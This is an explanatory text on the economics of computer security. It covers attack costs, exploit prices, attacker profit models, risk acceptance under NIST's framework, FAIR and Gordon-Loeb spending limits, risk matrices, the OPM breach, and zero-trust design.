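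Schneier found the same pattern in PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about whether its keys should have 1,024 or 2,048 bits. His tree showed that an attacker could record the victim's typing or alter the program on the victim's computer much more easily than break the keys. The user's passphrase was also far easier to guess than the 128-bit key that PGP generates for a message. He thought key length was probably among the least important influences on PGP's overall security.

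The costs in a tree also depend on who is attacking. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on server security, points out that these costs may assume the attacker hires other people for each task. A skilled attacker would do much of the work himself, so hours may be a better unit than dollars. Some attackers will also refuse certain routes. Schneier's example is a bored graduate student, who is unlikely to try bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals may be willing to risk prison. The engineer therefore removes the branches that a given attacker wouldn't use and recalculates the cost.

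### Exploit prices

The $100,000 price for a zero-day in the clinic's tree is invented, but such flaws do have a real market. Software companies pay *bug bounties*, which are rewards for reporting a flaw so the company can fix it. Brokers buy zero-days and sell them to customers who want to use them.

According to the news site ForkLog, Google paid about $17 million in bounties in 2025. Its record payment for a single report was $605,000 in 2022, for a chain of five flaws in Android. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the affected products' makers, usually pays between $500 and $150,000. It offers up to $1 million for exceptional attacks at its Pwn2Own hacking contests. SecurityWeek reported that Pwn2Own Ireland paid $1.2 million in 2026 for attacks on phones, printers, smart speakers and other products.

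Brokers advertise much larger sums. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that the broker Zerodium had raised its top price for an iPhone exploit from $500,000 to $1.5 million. Seven years later, the Russian firm Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploits, according to *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023). Better defences partly explain these prices. SecurityWeek notes that attackers can seldom take over a modern phone with a single flaw, so brokers look for whole chains of flaws. Operation Zero attributed its increase to high demand.

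An attack on a phone can cost much less than the broker's $20 million. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price and is worth what a particular buyer expects to gain from it, minus the costs of finding it, combining it with other flaws and keeping it working. The broker's figure is the maximum in an advertisement, which doesn't prove that anyone sold at that price. An attacker who finds the flaws himself doesn't pay it, and one who buys an exploit can use it many times before the maker fixes the flaws. Spread over a thousand phones, $20 million comes to $20,000 a phone.

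Bounties are somewhat easier to interpret. When Google paid $605,000 for the Android chain, the finder had presumably expected to spend less than that on the work, so the reward is a rough upper limit on what such a chain cost a skilled person at the time. If nobody claims a reward for a year, finding a flaw may well cost more than the reward, though possibly few people looked, or someone sold a flaw to a broker instead.

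### Routes that nobody has priced

Every method so far puts a price on the routes that engineers know about, but an attacker may use any route that exists. Let K be the known routes, R all the routes, and c(r) the cost of a route r. Since K is part of R,

the minimum of c(r) over R ≤ the minimum of c(r) over K.

If the engineers have estimated the cost of each known route correctly, a route they missed can only make the true cost of an attack lower than their figure. Suppose the clinic's practice manager throws worn-out, unencrypted backup disks into the skip behind the building. Anyone who takes one can get most of the patient database by buying only a cable. The clinic will still believe that an attack costs $15,000 until somebody uses a disk or thinks of looking in the skip.

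How far to trust a rating therefore depends on how thoroughly evaluators have searched for other routes. At the lowest levels of a Common Criteria evaluation, they search public sources for known weaknesses, while at the highest levels they also work through the design documents systematically. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, notes that evaluators typically don't recognise a flaw as a potential flaw if exploiting it needs very high attack potential. Missing such flaws does little harm while they remain hard to exploit, but an evaluator who hasn't noticed a flaw can't tell whether there is an easier way to exploit it.

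The search is most convincing where there are few possible routes or many people have looked. A safe has few routes in because it is a steel box with a door, and its testers have the blueprints. For a published cipher, researchers all over the world can look for a shortcut. Software is much harder to search. Coral, for example, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system. A 128-bit key on the clinic's laptops could create such confidence if it kept people from thinking about the skip.

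Schneier recommends giving the finished attack tree to someone else, who adds any attacks they can think of, and repeating this, possibly over several months. He admits that the process may still miss an attack. Bug bounties extend the search to strangers, who don't share the designers' assumptions about where to look.

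## Why do most attackers leave most targets alone?

A defender has to consider what an attacker would gain as well as what the attack would cost. In the clinic's attack tree, bribing an employee to copy the patient database costs $15,000. If a criminal could sell the 4,000 records for only a dollar each, he would lose $11,000, so someone motivated by money wouldn't attempt it.

### The profit condition

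Suppose an attack costs C per target, succeeds with probability p, and brings in G when it succeeds. An attacker who wants only money goes ahead if

pG > C.

Take an attack that works on 1% of the people it reaches, brings in $500 from each of them and costs $10 per attempt. The expected result is

0.01 × $500 − $10 = −$5 a target.

An attacker who tried it on 10,000 people would spend $100,000, take $500 from each of 100 victims, and lose $50,000 overall. To make a profit, he would need a success rate above 2%, a gain above $1,000 per victim, or a cost below $5 per attempt. Each of the 100 is worth robbing, but he can't tell in advance who they are, so he leaves all 10,000 alone.

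An attacker's cost, C, includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, as well as the break-in itself (Herley, 2014, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*). Herley argues that C is never quite zero, because if any attack were free, criminals would attack every target continuously and spam would crowd out all other traffic. If the cost were zero or the gain unlimited, the condition would no longer rule out any attack, and defenders would again have to block every possible one.

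Herley separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. In a *scalable* attack, such as bulk email or a self-spreading program, doubling the number of targets adds very little cost. The clinic's bulk criminal works this way, and Herley thinks everyone needs to defend against such attacks because they reach everyone. But most kinds of attack require work on each target, such as finding out where the target went to school to answer a security question. These attacks are profitable only if the attacker can pick the right people at low cost.

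### Why isn't everyone hacked?

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) ask why people with bad security habits don't lose their accounts again and again, as they should if security is only as strong as its weakest link. In a survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet by most estimates fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. The Internet then had about two billion users, and far fewer attackers to look for each one's weakest link.

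In their model, an attacker sends the same attack to N users. Let pᵢ be the chance that user i falls for it, Gᵢ the gain from that user, s the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, and C(N) the cost of the whole campaign. His expected profit is

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N).

Each user's precautions reduce one term of the sum. If enough people take precautions, the total falls below C(N) and the attacker gives up, which also spares the careless people who would have fallen for the attack. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defence. An attacker who is after one particular person doesn't face this defence. He attacks her weakest link by picking the method with the best chance of success for its cost.

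Their main example is a customer who has $100 in the bank and uses her dog's name as her password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If the three are independent, all of them hold for

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one customer in a million.

If a hundred criminals ran the same program, they would all get into the same account. On average, each would collect $1 for every million people attacked.

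The example assumes both the percentages and their independence. People who use a pet's name as a password may also post about their pets the most, which would make the attack more profitable. The example shows how widespread carelessness can coexist with little harm, but not what any real campaign earned. It also assumes that all the attackers do the same thing, whereas *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) considers AI agents that would each try something different.

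### How do criminals choose their victims?

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target *viable* if attacking it yields a profit. Let d be the share of viable targets in the population, G the net profit from each, and C the loss from attacking anyone else. Attacking everyone pays only if

d > C / (G + C).

This is the same profit condition, with d as the success rate and the cost deducted from the gain. If 1% of people are viable targets, attacks are profitable only when the net profit from each viable person is more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

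An attacker who lacks the resources to attack everyone has to guess who is viable from what he can see, such as where people live or work. His guesses can be wrong in the same two ways as a medical test. A *false positive* is a target he attacks for nothing, and a *false negative* is a viable target he passes over. If he becomes choosier to save effort, he also passes over more viable targets.

Herley works through the case of an attacker who guesses fairly well. Shown one viable person and one who isn't, he would rank them correctly nine times in ten. A success earns him nine times what a failure costs. If 10% of people are viable, his most profitable strategy reaches about 82% of them. Herley's formulas give much lower figures when viable people are rarer:

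| Viable people in the population | Share of them he attacks | Victims per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 8,180 |
| 1% | 34% | 340 |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | About 5 |

Viable people are 100 times rarer in the bottom row than in the top one, but the number of victims is about 1,800 times smaller. The attacker would also profit from robbing the other 95 viable people in the bottom row, but would waste too much effort looking for them.

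Real attackers may need to guess far better than this. In his paper on scale, Herley considers criminals who spy on screens and keyboards from close by. If one in 100,000 people were worth attacking and the criminal needed to succeed once in every 20 attempts, he would need a visible sign 5,000 times as common among good targets as among the rest. Even after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among women who don't. Wealth alone is not a sufficient sign, because the attacker must also be able to get the money out. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that attacks requiring work on each victim pay only if high value is easy to see and concentrated in a few people.

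Herley also uses false positives to explain why Nigerian scammers tell such an implausible story. Their emails promise a share of a West African fortune, which most people find comical. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that the scammer has to conduct himself. A more believable story would draw in sensible people, who would take up his time and then back out. Herley accepts that it would also attract more people who would pay, but he expects the overall profit to be lower.

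A post on the website Cognition and Culture, *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners with little money may be copying a cheap format that used to work, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the profit. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic of false positives, but it leaves Herley's explanation of the emails' wording a conjecture.

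Defenders can make attacks less profitable by wasting criminals' effort. Herley suggests that banks do this by creating fake accounts, and people who answer scam emails with no intention of paying have a similar effect.

### Why do attackers reuse old exploits?

Criminals who attack in bulk also have to decide when to invest in a new exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) proposed that these attackers wait as long as their old exploit brings in enough. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) developed the theory further and tested it on about two million attack records from users of Symantec's security software.

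Suppose an exploit works on a fraction θ of N computers, and their owners install the fix at a rate λ. After time t, the exploit still works on

N θ e^(−λt)

computers. If a million computers are vulnerable at first and owners fix 90% of them within six months, the exploit still works on 100,000, and using it costs almost nothing more. A new exploit has a large upfront cost, so it pays only if it opens up enough additional computers. A second flaw in the same version of the same program opens up few, because the attacker can already reach most of the machines that have it. The model therefore predicts one exploit per software version.

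The data largely support this. In the 2015 study, which covered more than a million computers, one vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks on each software version, and attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it. In the 2021 study, about 20% of attacks that came 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Internet Explorer 7 was only an apparent exception. Attackers used two flaws in it, but the second exploit mostly rearranged the first one's code and would have taken almost no effort to write. The results for server software were mixed.

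Allodi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which attackers on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, or

100 / 50,000 = 0.2%.

That figure is old, and the databases are now several times larger. It also includes only flaws whose use researchers could observe, so a zero-day that a spy used against a handful of people could easily be missing. The figure is good evidence that bulk attackers ignored most published flaws in those years, but it can't be used to estimate the share that attackers exploit today.

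The model also accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks reached, and the records don't show which attacks came from the same person. Allodi and colleagues suggest that defenders may sometimes do better to filter out the one exploit in circulation than to update the whole program. This works best while few others do it, because if most defenders blocked the popular exploit, it would stop making money and criminals would have a reason to buy the next one.

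### Who has a reason to prevent attacks?

In Florêncio and Herley's model, the effort that careful people put into security also partly protects careless people. Anderson had argued more broadly in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that problems are likely wherever the party who could protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

His main evidence comes from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The comparison is persuasive, but it involves only four countries,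 which may have differed in other ways.

Anderson also describes attacks in which criminals take over many people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that computer owners might spend $100 to protect themselves from attack, but probably not even $1 to stop their machines from being used against Amazon. He proposed that the operators of the networks where the traffic originates pay for the damage, so that they would press their customers to install protection.

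Buyers who can't judge security make the problem worse. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000. A supplier that spends heavily on secure software has the same problem if its customers can't tell its product from a competitor's cheaper one. The clinic and its patients would suffer most from a breach, but only the supplier can fix the code.

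These incentives help explain why p remains higher than it needs to be. How much a particular defender should spend is a separate question that depends on who accepts the remaining risk.

### What else restrains criminals?

The best evidence concerns how hard it is to turn access into money. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief with a stolen bank password therefore needs a *money mule*, someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method that can't be reversed. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts cancelling the transfers. Mules are harder to get than passwords, which helps explain why stolen passwords reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

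Other kinds of access also earned little. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million. Criminals could sell hijacked computers in rich countries in bulk for 10 to 18 cents each. These estimates draw on detailed studies of criminal businesses, but most describe conditions around 2010, and criminals have since found better ways to get paid.

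Competition lowers the gain further. If m criminals break into the same account, each can expect only about 1/m of what the victim loses. The easiest victims are therefore less attractive than they seem, because other criminals find them too. In one study that Florêncio and Herley cite, 71.8% of computers infected with a program called eZula had at least one other infection. This shows that criminals do infect the same computers, but not how much income they lose as a result. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker* also argues that when money mules are scarce, a larger supply of stolen passwords makes each one worth less.

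A shortage of skilled people might also hold attackers back. Allodi and colleagues consider whether only a handful of people can write reliable exploits, which would explain why so few exploits are in use even if attackers weren't reluctant to work. They doubt it because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they can't rule it out without observing the exploit writers. They also mention that the real bottleneck may be the supply of components and partners for an attack. Criminals can rent exploits, so one skilled writer can equip many unskilled attackers. A shortage of skill therefore limits the variety of attacks more than their number.

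Fear of arrest or retaliation adds to the cost of an attack. If each attempt carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a prison sentence that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid, that would add $5 to C. The evidence that such fears restrain criminals on the Internet is much weaker than the evidence on money. Anderson argued in a postscript, written just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that local defences weren't enough and that deterrence and retribution might be unavoidable. He compared the problem to piracy, which governments suppressed only after more than a century of treaties and naval actions, but he offered no data on computer crime. Florêncio and Herley's model can explain the low level of harm without any punishment, so the low level isn't evidence for deterrence either.

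### Attackers who don't need a profit

All of these restraints are weaker or absent for attackers who don't want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude people who act out of revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, as well as patient, well-funded groups that pursue particular targets. A spy only has to copy the file and a saboteur only has to stop the pump, so neither needs a money mule. A vandal may cause a large loss for almost no gain. Hackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of the journalist Mat Honan, then erased his devices without taking any money. An employee with a grudge already has a login, so an attack takes him almost no money or effort.

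The inequality pG > C could still describe these people, with G as whatever success is worth to them, but a defender can estimate the resale price of a password far more easily than the value of revenge. Allodi and Massacci leave targeted attackers out of their model because nobody can predict these attackers' motives and targets, and because there is little or no data to test a model against.

A determined attacker also needs only one way in. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw a year. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that they include the attacker's flaw is 1%. Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10%, but his assumptions lead to the lower figures, which favour the attacker more. In practice perhaps only 1% of the flaws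 matter for security, but Anderson thinks this changes the odds only slightly. He adds that a single fix, such as a new compiler, might remove many of those flaws at once.

Even for attackers who do want money, the gain can change suddenly. *Ransomware* is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for the key. He no longer has to find a buyer for the data, because he sells it back to the person who needs it most. Suppose an attack on the clinic costs $100 and succeeds 1% of the time. If the criminal can only resell the records for $4,000, his expected gain is

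0.01 × $4,000 = $40,

and he leaves the clinic alone. If the clinic would pay $50,000 to get its records back, his expected gain is

0.01 × $50,000 = $500,

and the attack is profitable, although the clinic's defences haven't changed. Herley gave ransomware one sentence in his survey of ways to make money from hijacked computers, and noted that it works best against people without good backups. The disk in the clinic's cupboard doesn't make the break-in any harder, but it reduces what the clinic would pay.

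## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and how?

Even with good backups, some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether the clinic can accept it. In a small business, the owner often makes this decision without noticing, by no longer buying defences. The US government requires a named official to sign an *authorization to operate*, a written decision to run a system and accept its residual risk.

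### How does an official come to sign?

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the procedure, which federal agencies have to follow and companies may adopt. The organisation first assigns roles and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then takes each system through six steps. Suppose a federal agency owned the clinic:

| Step | What the agency does | At the clinic |
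|---|---|---|
| Categorise | Rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | A false drug allergy record could kill someone, so the system is high-impact |
| Select | Chooses defences, called *controls*, to suit that rating | Disk encryption, access logs, offline backups |
| Implement | Puts the controls in place and describes them | The practice manager sets up the evening backup |
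| Assess | Checks that the controls work as intended | An assessor finds old logins still active, an untested backup and no spare power supply |
| Authorise | Has a senior official decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The regional director signs for one year |
| Monitor | Watches for changes in the system and its surroundings | The manager reports new flaws and staff changes |

The clinic can't edit the assessor's findings, but it can fix a flaw and ask for a new check, or attach a reply that disputes the finding. Suppose the manager closes the old logins the same day and promises to test the backup within 60 days. That promise goes into a *plan of action and milestones*, which lists the flaws the owner intends to correct, with the tasks, resources and dates for each. The director decides that a spare power supply isn't worth the money and accepts the risk of a power cut. An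 accepted flaw stays in the assessor's report but needs no entry in the plan. The clinic can therefore open with an untested backup and no spare power supply, even though both flaws are known.

The director decides whether the system may run, on what conditions, until when, and which events would trigger an earlier review. NIST requires the authorizing official to consider harm to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation, and to balance security against the agency's work. Advisers may analyse the risk, but only the official can accept it, and they can't delegate that duty.

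An authorization normally ends on its expiry date, which the official can bring forward if the risk grows. An *ongoing authorization* needs no expiry date, but the system must have passed a full initial review, and the agency must monitor it well enough for the official to keep judging the risk from current reports. An official can also withdraw an authorization if the owner breaks its conditions, for example by neglecting the monitoring.

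If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the official must refuse to authorize the system. A new system then stays off, and one already in use must halt all activity. The second rule is hard to enforce because halting the clinic's database would protect the records from thieves but also keep doctors from seeing their patients' allergies.

Refusing an upgrade can also leave a less safe version in use. *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (Kroger, 2026) describes military officials who block a new version with 90 vulnerabilities while the old one, with 100, keeps running. Kroger, whose company Rise8 builds software for government, wants officials to ask whether the system is safer than yesterday. That is the right comparison when the old version will otherwise stay in use. But officials can't make it by counting vulnerabilities alone, because one new flaw may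 be worse than all the ones the upgrade removed.

### Does the paperwork make systems safer?

An agency can complete every document and still have a weak system. In September 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced a replacement for its version of the framework. It criticised the old version for relying on "static checklists and manual processes" that left systems vulnerable. The new scheme has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into service, and departments should reuse each other's assessments.

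NIST's 2018 framework already allowed ongoing authorization and encouraged automation, although the announcement presented its replacement as a sharp break. Kroger accordingly blames the framework's slowness on misuse. The replacement has also taken longer than the announcement suggested. The department had yet to release its updated framework in February 2026, according to Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026). Rachel Bondi, a Navy technology officer, compared the existing process to checking whether a building is up to code, and wanted software to do most of it in the background. But NIST warns that automated tools may miss a control or part of one, so people still have to check those by hand.

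The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews cloud services for federal agencies, is further along. Agencies don't each have to repeat its assessment, but an agency that uses a service must still accept the risk to its own information. In June, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that a new route, 20x, was no longer a pilot. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* explains that under the new rules, cloud companies largely choose and justify their own security methods instead of following detailed prescriptions. FedRAMP will take no new certifications under the old route, Rev5, after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028. Since July 2026, its public marketplace has also had an "In Remediation" status, which shows buyers that the provider of a certified service still has problems to correct.

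The cost of outside checks has led the Pentagon to cut back on them elsewhere. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that in September 2026 the department suspended third-party assessments for its contractors, though their basic security duties remain. The department cited an estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that compliance "doesn't equal security" and amounts to a check at one point in time. Her criticism of the certificates is fair, but without an outside assessor, the department has to rely more on what contractors say about themselves.

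### How much is the remaining risk worth?

An official who reads that a risk is "moderate" can't tell whether a $150,000 control would be a bargain. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method devised by the security executive Jack Jones, uses the same multiplication as the clinic's laptop estimate but counts the loss in money:

expected annual loss = loss events per year × loss per event.

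Analysts can break both terms down further. Like NIST, they separate the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds. They also split the loss per event into direct costs, such as repairs, and costs from other people's reactions, such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

Suppose a company expects four serious attacks a year and each has a 5% chance of success. That makes 0.2 loss events a year, or one every five years. If each costs $2 million, the expected loss is

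0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000 a year.

A control that costs $150,000 a year would halve the frequency. The expected loss would fall to

0.1 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a year.

The control saves $200,000 for $150,000, so it is worth buying, and somebody has to accept the remaining $200,000.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so FAIR analysts use ranges. They might judge that nine losses in ten would fall between $150,000 and $7 million, with many small losses and a few very large ones. A computer then simulates a year by drawing a number of events, drawing a loss for each, and adding up the losses. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

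With a frequency of 0.2 and a lognormal distribution (a standard skewed curve) fitted to that range, the average loss per event is still about $2 million. Out of 10,000 simulated years without the control, about 8,200 have no loss, about 100 have losses above $7 million, and about ten have losses above $20 million. The average loss is $400,000 a year, but hardly any of the simulated years have a loss close to that.

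This matters most when one outcome would end the organisation. Suppose a company with $20 million in reserves faces either of these risks:

- a 10% chance each year of losing $2 million
- a 0.1% chance each year of losing $200 million

A 10% yearly chance of losing $2 million and a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $200 million both carry an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The company can cover the $2 million loss from its reserves, but the $200 million loss would close it permanently. A control that removed the larger risk for $250,000 a year would cost more than the expected loss it prevents, yet the company might sensibly buy it. FAIR can accommodate this if the managers set a separate limit on the chance of ruin, but the estimate of that chance depends on the largest losses, for which there is the least data.

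Thin data is the main criticism of the whole approach. A company that has gone ten years without a breach might suppose that its risk is low. If the true frequency were 0.3 a year, however, it would still have had a 5% chance of ten clean years:

e^(−0.3 × 10) ≈ 0.05.

After ten years without a breach, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about one breach every three years. Attackers also change their methods, so even a long record may describe conditions that no longer exist.

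Hubbard and Seiersen reply in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) that people who call a risk "moderate" are relying on the same thin data and hiding how unsure they are. An estimate also only needs to be good enough for the decision. The $150,000 control halves the frequency of a $2 million loss, so it pays for itself whenever the original frequency is above 0.15 a year, and an analyst who is confident of that doesn't need a more exact figure. This reply works less well for the company with ten clean years, because its record is compatible with frequencies on both sides of 0.15. The company can use the calculation to see what it needs to find out, but not to decide whether to buy the control.

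### Is there a limit to sensible spending?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. Let v be the chance of a breach without further spending, L the loss from it, and S(z) the chance of a breach after the company has spent z. The company chooses z to maximise

(v − S(z)) L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that the company cares only about its own average loss, that L is fixed, and that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. They studied two families of S. In one of them, equal amounts of spending cut the remaining chance by equal percentages:

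S(z) = v e^(−kz).

The best amount is where the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, which gives

z = ln(kvL) / k.

Dividing the optimal spending by the expected loss vL gives ln(a)/a, where a = kvL. This is never more than 1/e, so the company should spend at most about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit holds for the other family of functions.

For an expected loss of $400,000, Gordon and Loeb's ceiling is about $147,000, assuming the company can spend any amount. The control in the FAIR example costs $150,000 but is still worth buying, because the company must buy all of it or none. If the company could buy a smaller version, and the control followed Gordon and Loeb's curve, it would do best to spend about $133,000.

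Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every S that meets their general assumptions. Willemson (2006) showed that it doesn't, with a case in which a company should spend up to half the expected loss. By relaxing the assumptions slightly, he brought the share close to 100%. If every dollar removed $1.05 of expected loss until none was left, each dollar would bring a profit, so the company should spend about 95% of the expected loss. Lelarge (2012) proved that the 37% ceiling does hold if each further dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by no larger a percentage than the one before. Real defences may not meet this condition, because much of the benefit of closing off a system may come only when the last gap is closed.

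The ceiling also leaves out the losses a breach causes outside the company. Gordon and Loeb added these losses in a 2015 paper with Lucyshyn and Zhou, and found that the best level of spending for society rises by up to 37% of them. A company that would lose $1 million from a breach while its customers lost $10 million could follow the original rule and still spend far too little.

### Can coloured grids rank risks?

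Instead of such arithmetic, many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high, and often a colour. Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

Take a grid with two rows and two columns. A likelihood above 50% a year counts as high, and so does a loss above $500,000. A risk is low if both ratings are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Now compare two risks:

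| Risk | Chance a year | Loss | Label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen equipment | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| Corrupted records | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |

The "low" risk is four times as large as the "medium" one. In Cox's general case, a risk with a loss of c million dollars has a likelihood of 0.75 − c, so more damaging risks are less likely. Both risks in the table fit this formula. A risk is rated low only if c is between 0.25 and 0.5, where the expected loss, c(0.75 − c), is at least 0.125 million dollars. Every medium risk has an expected loss below that. A manager who dealt with medium risks first would therefore get every comparison between a medium risk and a low one wrong, and would do better by choosing at random.

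Computer attacks often fit this pattern, since nuisances are common and disasters rare. Defenders of the matrix answer that it is meant to sort a long list quickly and get people talking, and that a more exact ranking needs numbers they don't have. Finer grids also produce fewer of these errors. These are reasonable grounds for using a matrix to decide which risks to study, but not which to accept, because the corrupted records might never get a second look.

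### Who bears the risk that an official accepts?

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees and, in 2015, also ran most of the government's background investigations. Applicants for a security clearance had to list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and sometimes mental health treatment. In November 2014 the agency's inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that year were running without a valid authorization. Two of the 11 supported most of the agency's other systems. The auditors recommended that the director consider shutting down the unauthorized systems, but OPM kept them running to avoid interrupting its work.

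Intruders had already got into OPM's systems with a contractor's login, and by the time of the report they had copied the background investigation files. OPM discovered the theft in April 2015. That month its chief information officer extended all the expired authorizations at once, which the auditors refused to accept as a substitute for assessing the systems. The agency later announced that the thieves had taken background records on 21.5 million people, 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, and the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees. OPM's director resigned in July.

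A valid authorization might not have prevented any of this, because an official could have signed one for the same systems with the same flaws. But a proper assessment would have shown those flaws to an official who had to accept them or have them fixed. The auditors had found, for example, that none of OPM's 47 major systems required employees to log in with their government smart cards. Requiring a card as well as a password makes a stolen password much less useful to an intruder.

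The people in the files had not accepted the risk. Applicants had to hand over the information to get the job, and about 1.8 million of the 21.5 million people were spouses, partners and others who had never applied. Nobody can replace the fingerprints that were stolen. The government paid for identity monitoring, and in 2022 a court approved a settlement of $63 million, or about $3 a person, though only people who could show a financial loss could claim a share. If the average harm was just $100 a person, the total was $2.15 billion, 34 times the settlement.

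NIST's framework does tell officials to weigh harm to individuals. Governments routinely accept risks on citizens' behalf, and OPM could hardly have asked 21.5 million people for their consent. But the official who accepts this kind of risk feels its two sides unequally, because shutting down a system causes complaints the next morning, whereas a breach may never come, or may come under a successor. A FAIR analysis may not correct this, because it usually counts harm to outsiders only through what it costs the organisation in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. People can't move their OPM files to a competitor, so a breach wouldn't lose OPM customers.

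## What happens after an attacker gets in?

The Office of Personnel Management discovered its intruders months after they had copied the files. Many engineers now *assume breach*, which means they design a system on the premise that an attacker is already inside part of it. They do this because, as Ron Ross of NIST says in CyberScoop's *NIST engineering guide update provides advice for securing legacy IT systems*, complex systems will always have a practically unlimited supply of vulnerabilities "that we can't know about". They still try to keep attackers out, but they also ask what an intruder on a clinic receptionist's computer could reach, who would notice him, and how the clinic would keep treating patients.

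### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Older networks checked users at the edge and trusted them once inside, so anyone with a stolen login could reach a broad collection of files and machines. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide written for NIST, gives the example of an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then mix freely at the gates. The guide describes *zero trust*, an approach that treats the inside of a network as no safer than the outside and checks each request separately.

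Suppose a technician at the clinic's software supplier asks to open the patient database. A program called a policy engine checks who is asking, whether his computer is up to date, the time, and how he normally uses his account. If it approves the request, a second program opens a connection for that session only. A gateway in front of the database monitors the connection and can close it. The technician would need a separate approval to open the backup system.

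The rules give each person or program only the access its task requires, a principle called *least privilege*. The receptionist can change appointments but can't export the database, so a criminal who takes over her account can't export it either. *Segmentation* divides the network into small parts with a check at each boundary, which keeps an intruder on a laptop away from the server. Monitoring records what devices and accounts do, to catch intruders and improve the rules.

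The policy engine is a weak point in zero trust, because whoever controls it can approve their own requests. Rose and colleagues list this among the threats. They also describe their principles as an ideal that few organisations will fully meet, and expect most to combine zero trust with older defences at the edge of the network.

In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, NIST makes a more pessimistic assumption, which is that a skilled and patient attacker will break in and stay for a long time. It sets four goals:

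| Goal | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Be prepared for trouble | Staff practise working for a day without computers |
| Withstand | Keep essential work going | Each morning the receptionist prints the day's appointments with the patients' allergies |
| Recover | Restore what the attack damaged | The supplier rebuilds the server and loads the backup |
| Adapt | Change the system as threats change | The clinic moves its backups to a separate login |

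Several of NIST's techniques work even if nobody detects the intruder. If the clinic rebuilt its server from a clean copy every night, it would remove even an attacker it had never noticed, though he could return the next day by the same route. Rebuilding doesn't help against someone who has altered the server's built-in software or the tools programmers use to produce the clean copy.

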